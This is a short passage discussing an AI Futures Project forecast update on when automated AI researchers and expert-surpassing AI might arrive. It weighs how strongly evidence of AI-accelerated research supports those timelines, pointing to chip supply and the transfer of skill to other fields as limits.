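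The November update by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, made without this evidence, predicted automated AI researchers in 2027. It also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected automated researchers soonest gave only a 50 percent chance that they would arrive before 2029. The main evidence for the update was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. This estimate is a good reason to expect automated researchers sooner, but a weaker reason to expect them to surpass experts in every other field within months, because that also depends on the supply of chips, the value of $r$, and how well skill at AI research carries over to other fields.
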